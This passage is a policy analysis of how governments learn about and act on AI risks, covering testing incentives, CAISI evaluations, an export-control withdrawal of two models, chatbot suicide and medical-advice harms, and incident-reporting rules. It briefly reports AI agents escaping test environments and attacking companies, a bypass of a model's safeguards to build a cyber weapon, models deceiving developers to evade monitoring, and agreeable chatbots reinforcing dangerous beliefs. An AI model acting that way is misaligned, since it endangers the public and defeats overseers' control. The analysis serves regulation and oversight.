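Drug trials show what can happen without a duty to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. Of the 38 trials with positive results, 37 had been published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 had not been published, and another 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive. Most doctors did not know the missing trials existed,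 so they could hardly treat the lack of published results as a bad sign.

American law has addressed that problem since 2007. Sponsors must register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and must generally post results within a year of collecting the main data. Because sponsors register these trials before anyone knows the results, they cannot later conceal that a trial took place.

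Many trial sponsors have not complied with the law. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020, *The Lancet*) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results and found that 41% had reported them on time and 64% had reported them at all. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021.

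These figures are weak evidence of whether the duty led companies to run fewer trials. Drug companies need trials to get a product approved, so they cannot respond to a reporting rule by not testing, as frontier AI developers in the United States can. Any discouraging effect in medicine would show up in optional work. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies can be said to know, gives a hypothetical example in which a data scientist spots a possible problem with a drug and her manager, afraid of losing FDA approval, tells her to stick to the approved analysis plan.

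AI developers could copy the registration rule by filing the design of an uplift trial before the first participant starts. That would stop a company from quietly dropping a trial with a bad result, but it would not require the company to run one.

### What is known about AI developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, gives them 32% on risks, a lower score than on capabilities. It attributes the gap to incentives, since capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting a risk could bring lawsuits. The gap is consistent with the economic argument but equally consistent with ordinary secrecy, because a company that reports no result may have run the test and withheld the result, or may never have run it.

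*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing AI for users of different ages, claims that companies design their internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. It attributes this to commercial pressure and tight schedules. It predicts that companies will put off studying developmental harms the most, because these appear slowly and are hard to trace to a cause. The same reasoning would apply to harm from years of slightly bad medical advice.

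*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to share stress-test results that reveal weak safeguards in models they use only internally, although outsiders could learn the most from those results. All of these arguments are based on reasoning about incentives, not on counts of tests that companies decided against running. The worked example also leaves out some of the reasons developers have to test, such as their own safety thresholds.

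### Requiring the test

Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, since no firm could then avoid disclosure by staying ignorant. But actual testing rules cover only some risks. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

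The EU has gone furthest toward compulsory testing of AI. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and the maximum fine for breaking the general-purpose model rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is well above the $5 million that would restore testing in the example. A skipped evaluation would also leave an obvious gap in the report that a provider sends to the AI Office. A weak evaluation is harder to spot, so the office's power to run its own evaluations matters more in that case. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* treats evaluation that the regulator controls and paperwork that the provider controls as having different effects.

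SB 53 makes a large developer's promises enforceable. If its framework commits it to the $2 million test, it could be fined $1 million for skipping the test, but that penalty lowers the threshold under the duty only from 70 to 60. The company can also avoid the penalty by promising less. ARI adds that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

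Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* for going further than disclosure. In their model, developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic each one is. Charging developers for expected harm fails because the right charge depends on those hidden beliefs. Charging them for actual harm also fails, because optimists do not expect to pay, and limits on liability make this worse. The best policy in the model is to require a trial release to a limited number of users when uncertainty is high, then let the regulator decide whether to allow a full release.

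This amounts to licensing, which none of the American disclosure laws provides for. It would suit the risks of medical advice better than those of biological weapons. In the model, harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small release carries a small risk. With biological weapons, a single malicious user among the first thousand could be enough to start an outbreak.

The effect of a safety standard also depends on who has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer whose product other companies adapt. A weak standard that applies only to the adapters can make the final product less safe than no standard, because the general developer spends less on safety and leaves more of the safety work to the adapters. In one of the paper's examples, this happened in two of three fields, and standards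 for both the general developer and the adapters prevented it. A law that required only medical chatbot companies to test their products could have the same effect.

### Auditors and outside testers

In Illinois's yearly audits, an auditor can report that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework. This fills much of the gap that ARI sees in SB 53. But the auditor cannot add a test that neither the law nor the framework requires.

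Two recently signed California laws take a different approach. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organizations that can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November, state officials proposed making independent testing compulsory.

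If a company can refuse outside testers, a duty to disclose their results may discourage it from inviting them, just as it may discourage the company from running its own tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside developers, notes that companies may be more willing to host a review if nothing about it is published. But the public could not then judge whether the company had fixed what the evaluators found. A published summary is a reasonable compromise, provided that the developer can correct factual errors and ask for redactions while the evaluators keep control of the text. A company that keeps outsiders away can miss problems like the one SecureBio's testing found in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was repaired before release.

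### Legal protection

Outsiders who test models without an invitation take a legal risk. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies could promise this protection in their contracts without waiting for a law. It would also weaken a company's reason to avoid testing, because outsiders would be more likely to find and disclose the flaws it chose not to look for.

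Existing law may already punish some deliberate ignorance. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* argues that a firm's choice not to run a cheap test that would almost certainly have revealed the truth could be evidence of willful blindness. The doctrine requires the firm to know that a flaw is highly probable, so a 10% chance would not be enough. A company whose previous model had failed the same test would have a much weaker defense.

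Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to protect companies as well, arguing that without safe harbors they may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Such protection needs limits. Suppose $20 million of the $50 million cost of disclosure comes from lawsuits over the disclosure itself. Shielding the company from those suits lowers the threshold under the duty from 70 to 50, so a company with an X of 60 would now test. If the shield also covered liability for harm caused by the flaw, and that took $20 million off X, the same company would have an X of 40 and would again choose not to test.

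## What governments do with the information

In 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the US national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi (2026) recounts in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that he advised waiting. His team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual number of cases.

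Panjabi argues that nobody has made a similar agreement about AI and biology. Bill Gates warned this year that AI had crossed a threshold for biological attacks, but no government had decided in advance how to respond. An official who learned that 24 of 100 novices had succeeded with a company's model, compared with 14 without it, would also have no agreed response to follow. Her options would depend heavily on which office she worked in.

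### The offices that receive the reports

Biden's order sent companies' reports to the Commerce Department, where BIS had the legal power to demand answers. The department's model-testing specialists worked in a separate body, now best known as CAISI. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

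The center has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan, which brings this year's funding to about $15 million. The center nevertheless has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI.

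Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The acting director, Arvind Raman, is an engineer who also runs the center's parent institute, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Transformer sees a more basic weakness in the fact that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to the center.

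The EU's AI Office has far more authority than the state offices, which have no testers. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and order changes.

| Recipient | Can it test the model? | What it can do after a worrying report |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | yes, if the company agrees | advise the company and other officials |
| EU AI Office | yes, with or without agreement | demand information; the Commission can fine the provider or restrict the model |
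| California's Office of Emergency Services | no | forward critical incident reports to other agencies |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | no | pass the company's summaries to other agencies |
| Illinois's emergency-management agency | no | ask to see more of the company's audit, within limits |

### The part health agencies play

No health agency appears in that table. The closest any comes to a formal role is through TRAINS, a federal task force on AI and national security whose members take part in CAISI's evaluations. The National Institutes of Health was a member when the Commerce Department created the task force in November 2024. Federal biologists may therefore see how a model did on a virology test, but state health departments probably won't.

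The White House also lost much of its own biosecurity expertise. About 30 people worked on the subject there at the end of Biden's term, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. Trump cut the team, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. His administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

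The federal government has since done some rebuilding. In August 2026 the White House was reportedly starting an initiative that would involve its cybersecurity office and a senior official from the Department of Health and Human Services. OpenAI had recently held several briefings on biological risk for the White House and half a dozen agencies. Officials may well learn more from these briefings than from a summary filed with California, but a company can stop giving them at any time.

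### What can follow a worrying report

If the company in the example reported its trial accurately and released the model anyway, the EU's AI Office could ask for more of the participants' conversations and then run its own evaluation. If that raised a serious, well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission could require the provider to reduce the risk, or could restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It would probably discuss voluntary commitments with the provider first, as the Act allows. An increase from 14 to 24 successes, with a confidence interval that includes no effect, would be more likely to lead to questions than to a recall.

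Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but releasing a risky model is not itself a violation. A company violates the law by failing to publish or report required information, making misleading statements, or breaking its own safety framework. If it reports honestly and its framework allows the release, it cannot be fined under SB 53.

The EU's fines can also be much larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum of 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company could treat the smaller sum as a cost of doing business, though a public lawsuit might hurt it more than the fine.

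State officials can still use other laws after harm occurs. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A suit like this might deter carelessness, but it would come too late to prevent the outbreak that prompted it.

Often only the company acts. Panjabi describes Anthropic's recent disclosure of five cases in which people misused its models for biology. One case involved a researcher who studied how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts. Panjabi thinks officials should have asked what the model could and could not have helped the researcher do, because a person with a protocol still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

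He proposes three signs to watch for, each paired with a response:

- If a person without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgment, independent evaluators should red-team models before release.
- If somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory, design tools should include watermarking and tracing.
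- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, DNA suppliers and remotely operated laboratories should screen more of their orders.

The hypothetical trial gives only weak evidence about the first and third signs, because the novices did a harmless exercise and the effect was uncertain. Pairing signs with responses is useful because it would make officials decide in advance how strong the evidence must be. According to Panjabi, the third response requires action by Congress, where a bipartisan Senate bill on DNA screening has not moved since January.

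### Testing models directly

Since 2025 the federal government has moved from asking companies about their tests toward running its own. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five leading American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which tests of dangerous abilities require.

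These evaluations cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. The center also works with outside partners on new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. The government chose the subject. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The questions cover realistic work that could serve good or bad ends instead of openly harmful requests.

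Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. A government with its own copy of such a test can repeat it on every new model and compare developers, which BIS could not easily have done with answers to its questionnaires.

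The public might not learn the results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials had the center take down the announcement later in May and told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. The center kept testing, and by November its officials were informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics feared that the administration could alter or mute their findings to please the industry, while others thought working closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already reported a plan to move three senior officials there.

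Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a second channel. He had delayed an earlier draft that gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* notes that the final version cut this to 30. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in steps:

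- Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models."
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose the partners who get it early.

The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to partners, so officials may see it well before the public does. The order also rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing.

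The benchmark measures only cyber ability, not biological risk, and the only health institutions the order mentions are rural hospitals, which may get help with cybersecurity. A model that was outstanding at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues more broadly that the order leaves out public safety altogether.

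The administration completed the framework in early August but has not published it, so nobody outside the scheme can check whether it went further. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says only the participating companies know the details. Accounts of the framework describe a review of cybersecurity risks. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

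Semafor partly defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In its view, the framework's real use is to give the government early warning of new abilities, including ones it might want for its own cyber operations. This fairly describes an intelligence program, but it is less reassuring for public health, because a hospital or vaccine maker preparing for an outbreak gains nothing from a warning that stays inside the NSA.

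Direct testing avoids several weaknesses of company reports, since officials choose the questions and see the raw answers. But it still depends on the company's cooperation, and it gives officials no power to act on the results. For biology, the United States relies on CAISI's voluntary agreements, which have no permanent legal basis.

### Withdrawing two models with export controls

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis. Export regulations cover technology as well as goods, and they treat showing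 controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a license requirement at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without first proposing a rule.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were fully available again on July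 1.

The episode shows that an administration can stop a model in an afternoon without a licensing law, provided that the company obeys. It is less clear whether a court would have upheld the letter. Export controls most naturally cover a model's weights, which Fable's users never received. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The Harvard Law Review adds that BIS has said potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it, and that Trump's own administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Just Security says such letters have been used before but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

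An export rule is also poorly suited to a public-health danger because it restricts only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American who wanted help with anthrax would have kept his access. The order protected against such users only as a side effect.

Government testing seems to have mattered little to the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before the withdrawal and that Fall received a briefing on its abilities, but that presidential advisers and business leaders competing for influence decided the outcome. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the letter the preclearance regime that Trump's order had disclaimed, with even less process.

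Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in early July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no company can now treat such a request as voluntary. The group, which is politically opposed to Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects that a president acting in secret could favor one company or party over another. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) raises the concern that foreign customers will hesitate to rely on American models.

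The government's response can also discourage disclosure. According to Sacks, the trouble began when a partner found a flaw and the government heard about it. A company that expects the same treatment has a reason to invite fewer testers. The worked example about testing describes the same problem, but here the company cannot estimate the consequences of testing, because nobody has published which results would lead to a letter.

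### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators have long had powers that AI officials lack. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended in *Safe before sale* (2023) that governments borrow from the FDA's oversight of new drugs and high-risk medical devices. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and effective. The FDA sees the evidence throughout development, can refuse approval, and monitors the product once it is on sale.

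In the imagined uplift trial, this approach would reverse the burden of proof. Under California's law, the company may release its model unless somebody can show that it broke a rule. An FDA for models could conclude that a trial that could not rule out a tripling of novices' success does not demonstrate safety, and ask for a bigger one. It would also have the protocol and the raw data, as the FDA does from drug companies. These advantages depend on the agency having experts and money. The FDA spends billions of dollars a year, while CAISI has about $15 million.

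The comparison with drug approval also fails in other ways. A drug has a stated use, a dose and a group of patients, so the agency can weigh benefit against harm for those people. A general model has no single use, and an agency cannot sensibly weigh the benefit to a student who learns biology from it against a small chance of an epidemic. The people harmed by a weapon would mostly be strangers to the user. Researchers also cannot run a trial in which some participants try to start an outbreak, so evaluators have to use harmless stand-ins and guess what the results imply about a real weapon.

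A language model could also be out of date by the end of an FDA-style review, since the FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Developers keep changing their models after release, while the chemistry of an approved pill stays the same. Approval would have to cover later changes too, or a company could pass the test with one version and sell another.

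The comparison with drug approval works better for openness, because the FDA publishes its rules for approval and its reasons for approving most new drugs. It also works better for a chatbot sold to diagnose patients, since such a product has a stated use and can go through a trial. The less a product is tied to a particular purpose, the less useful drug approval is as a model.

### Proposals for stronger powers

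California has come closest to proposing an approval system. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of the ideas, including a way to shut models down, had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024. The Governor of California released the resulting recommendations on November 18. Their main proposals are:

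- The state, not each company, would set baseline standards for safety and security.
- Independent organizations with state licenses would test models during training, development and use, and give regulators their findings without redactions.
- Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.
- Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

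California officials cannot currently order such a shutdown. The proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* would give developers protections that Anthropic did not have in June. The state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

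The recommendations also address the limited independence of testers in company-paid audits. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report suggests that officials could assign the evaluators. Its proposals are not binding unless the Legislature acts, and legislators return to Sacramento on December 7.

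A result like 24 against 14 would not justify a shutdown under these conditions, since it shows no imminent threat. It would matter under the baseline standards if they set a required size for uplift trials or a maximum acceptable effect. The recommendations leave these numbers to be set later.

Bills in Congress have focused first on making CAISI permanent. The House science committee has unanimously approved one that would write the center into law and allow it $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, as saying that the center needs about $100 million. The draft Great American AI Act would provide that sum and have the center license private auditors. Companies would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its advice. Two more recent proposals, the Frontier Act and the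 AI Kill Switch Act, deal with the government's power to restrict a model.

Industry leaders have asked for some of this power themselves. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Khan compares Anthropic's framework to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed:

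- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He opposes a general pause. The power over training would go beyond anything in Biden's order. It would also be the power best suited to a biological danger, because officials could step in before there were any weights to steal.

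Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can pay for embedded evaluators more easily than a startup can. But a rule limited to the largest developers would spare most startups. Anthropic may also want rules because it has already been affected by government action taken without them.

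The free-speech objection may be harder to answer. If courts treat a model's outputs as speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Courts might strike down a vague standard such as "unacceptable risk", which is another reason to define thresholds for biological tests in advance. Congress would also have to create the licensing power, since no agency now has a general power to license models.

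### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal action could weaken the state proposals before they are enacted. Trump's December 2025 order set up the task force to challenge state laws in court, and Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) notes that it also ties some federal funding to what states legislate. A president cannot strike down a state law alone, so the order also seeks a uniform federal law from Congress. Morrison Foerster (2025) points out that the final text limits which state laws Congress should override. It exempts child-safety laws, for example, but not laws on catastrophic risk.

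OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for a national standard. It would cover chemical and biological threats, hacking and loss of control, so it is wider than the June order. Khan criticizes OpenAI for spelling out the override of state laws in much more detail than the methods of measurement, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on.

Most Democrats rejected the override clause in the Great American AI Act as too broad, and Transformer reports that this all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. If Congress did override the state laws before giving CAISI any authority, the company with the virology trial could release its model without publishing the result, and the officials best able to judge the result would see it only if the company chose to show them.

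## Everyday health harms and incident reports

Much of the evidence about bad medical and mental-health advice from chatbots appears only after people start using them, and most of it is in companies' records. Officials can act on it only if the companies publish it, somebody sues, or a law requires a report.

### How many people talk to a chatbot in a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. If the 2025 shares still hold, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis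 or mania.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot because the conversations are so rare. Suppose the true share of users with suicidal planning is 0.10%. A detection system that finds 90% of these people and wrongly flags only six in every 10,000 other users would report 0.15%, an overcount of half a million people among a billion users.

The figures also count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. A billion people are roughly an eighth of the world's population, so if ChatGPT's users were typical, around 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use ChatGPT to know whether it raises or lowers that number.

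OpenAI reported only the change in its rate of bad replies, though the rate itself would be more informative. The company estimated that an updated model had cut by 65% the share of replies about self-harm and suicide that fell short of its standards. That would reduce a share of 10% to 3.5%, or a share of 1% to 0.35%. If 1.5 million people each received one reply on these subjects a week, 52,500 replies a week would be bad at the 3.5% rate and 5,250 at the 0.35% rate.

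More recent results conflict. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, published much worse results for ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that the group used 201 prompts that clinical experts thought called for crisis resources. The share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, and about a quarter of the later replies offered no medical resource.

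The group also found that alerts to parents came late or not at all. OpenAI objected that parent and teen accounts can take hours to link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. That delay could explain some missing alerts, though the group says some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. It wouldn't explain why fewer replies named a hotline.

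### Harmful medical advice

Estimates of how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice come mostly from doctors grading replies. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions from patients. Doctors rated 5% of replies unsafe for the best chatbot and 13% for the two worst. The models are now old, and a reply that a doctor calls unsafe may do no harm if the patient ignores it. The British trial by Bean and colleagues showed that people often don't follow a model's advice.

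Confirmed injuries mostly appear in the medical literature as single case reports. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to stop eating table salt and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide without asking why. Their test makes the man's account plausible, but a state health department would have almost no data for estimating how many such cases occur.

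### What the lawsuits allege

State attorneys general have responded to these harms with consumer-protection law. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 wrote to 13 companies about several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. According to Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, others want AI companies to protect children*, the coalition asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings.

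Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. They allege that a chatbot designed to be agreeable reinforces dangerous beliefs, gives harmful medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

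No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that they may all concern events before the teen version appeared, but the states say it is far from clear that the current product is any safer. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

Some of the underlying facts are better established than the legal claims. Digital Trends reports a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting that followed long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Transcripts can show what the chatbot said in such cases, but not what the person would have done without it. Seven suicides are also far too few to reveal an effect among the tens of thousands that would be expected anyway. A court can still hold a company responsible for one death based on the evidence in that case,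 and lawsuits may reveal internal figures that the companies have not published.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws on frontier models define incidents narrowly. Under California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of these events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
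- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that are already reportable.

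New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories and the same 24-hour rule, but otherwise gives developers 72 hours to report an incident from when they reasonably believe it has occurred. The text published by the New York State Senate sets penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Members of the public can also file reports in both states, but officials are only required to review those from developers.

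Under EU rules, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of several grave results, including a single person's death or serious harm to a single person's health, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. Providers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, gives signatories 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories must report even if they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model contributed.

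### Three test cases

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025 after months of conversations with a ChatGPT persona she had used as a therapist. Neither her parents nor her human therapist knew she was suicidal. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations.

One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk in the California and New York statutes. A lawyer might argue that the chatbot's replies were a "loss of control," which requires only one death and which neither statute defines. But the argument is weak because the company could still change or switch off the model at any time.

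An equivalent death in Europe would probably be reportable if the company had good reason to suspect that the replies contributed. The company could contest this by citing the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which don't include general-purpose models as such. The guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a chatbot that agrees with a despairing user because its developer trained it to be agreeable may not be deviating. However, the phrase "directly or indirectly" suggests that lawmakers wanted a broader reading.

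Suppose that an update makes a chatbot recommend an adult dose of a medicine for small children. Five thousand parents see the advice, and 60 children become seriously ill at home over a month. SB 53 would not cover this, because wrong dosing is not on the statute's list, even though 60 exceeds its threshold of 50 and a prosecutor could argue that one faulty update is a single incident. In Europe the company would have 15 days from learning of the model's role to report, and it could cover similar cases in one report. If the parents noticed the mistake and no child fell ill, this would be a near miss under the code, which on its own does not require a report.

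The last case is closer to what the state laws are for. A man uses a model to prepare a toxin and plans to put it in a canteen's food, but the police arrest him before anybody eats it. Because nobody was hurt, there is no "harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk, and the company has nothing to report in California or New York. If two people had eaten the food and survived, the duty to report would depend on whether a risk to more than 50 people has "materialized" when it injures two. The company could also argue that the model gave him nothing he couldn't have found elsewhere. In Europe, the two injuries would be reportable if serious, and the foiled attempt would be a near miss.

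| Case | California and New York | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| suicide after long chatbot use | no report | within 10 days, if the company suspects the model contributed |
| wrong dose, 60 children seriously ill | no report | within 15 days |
| wrong dose, nobody seriously ill | no report | no separate report |
| poisoning stopped by police | no report | no separate report |
| poisoning, two people seriously ill | unclear | within 15 days |

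The result is oddest for the foiled poisoning, because an official trying to prevent an outbreak would learn more from it than from almost any other event, and could do so before anyone was hurt. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but does not similarly encourage them to report failed attempts.

### Who notices

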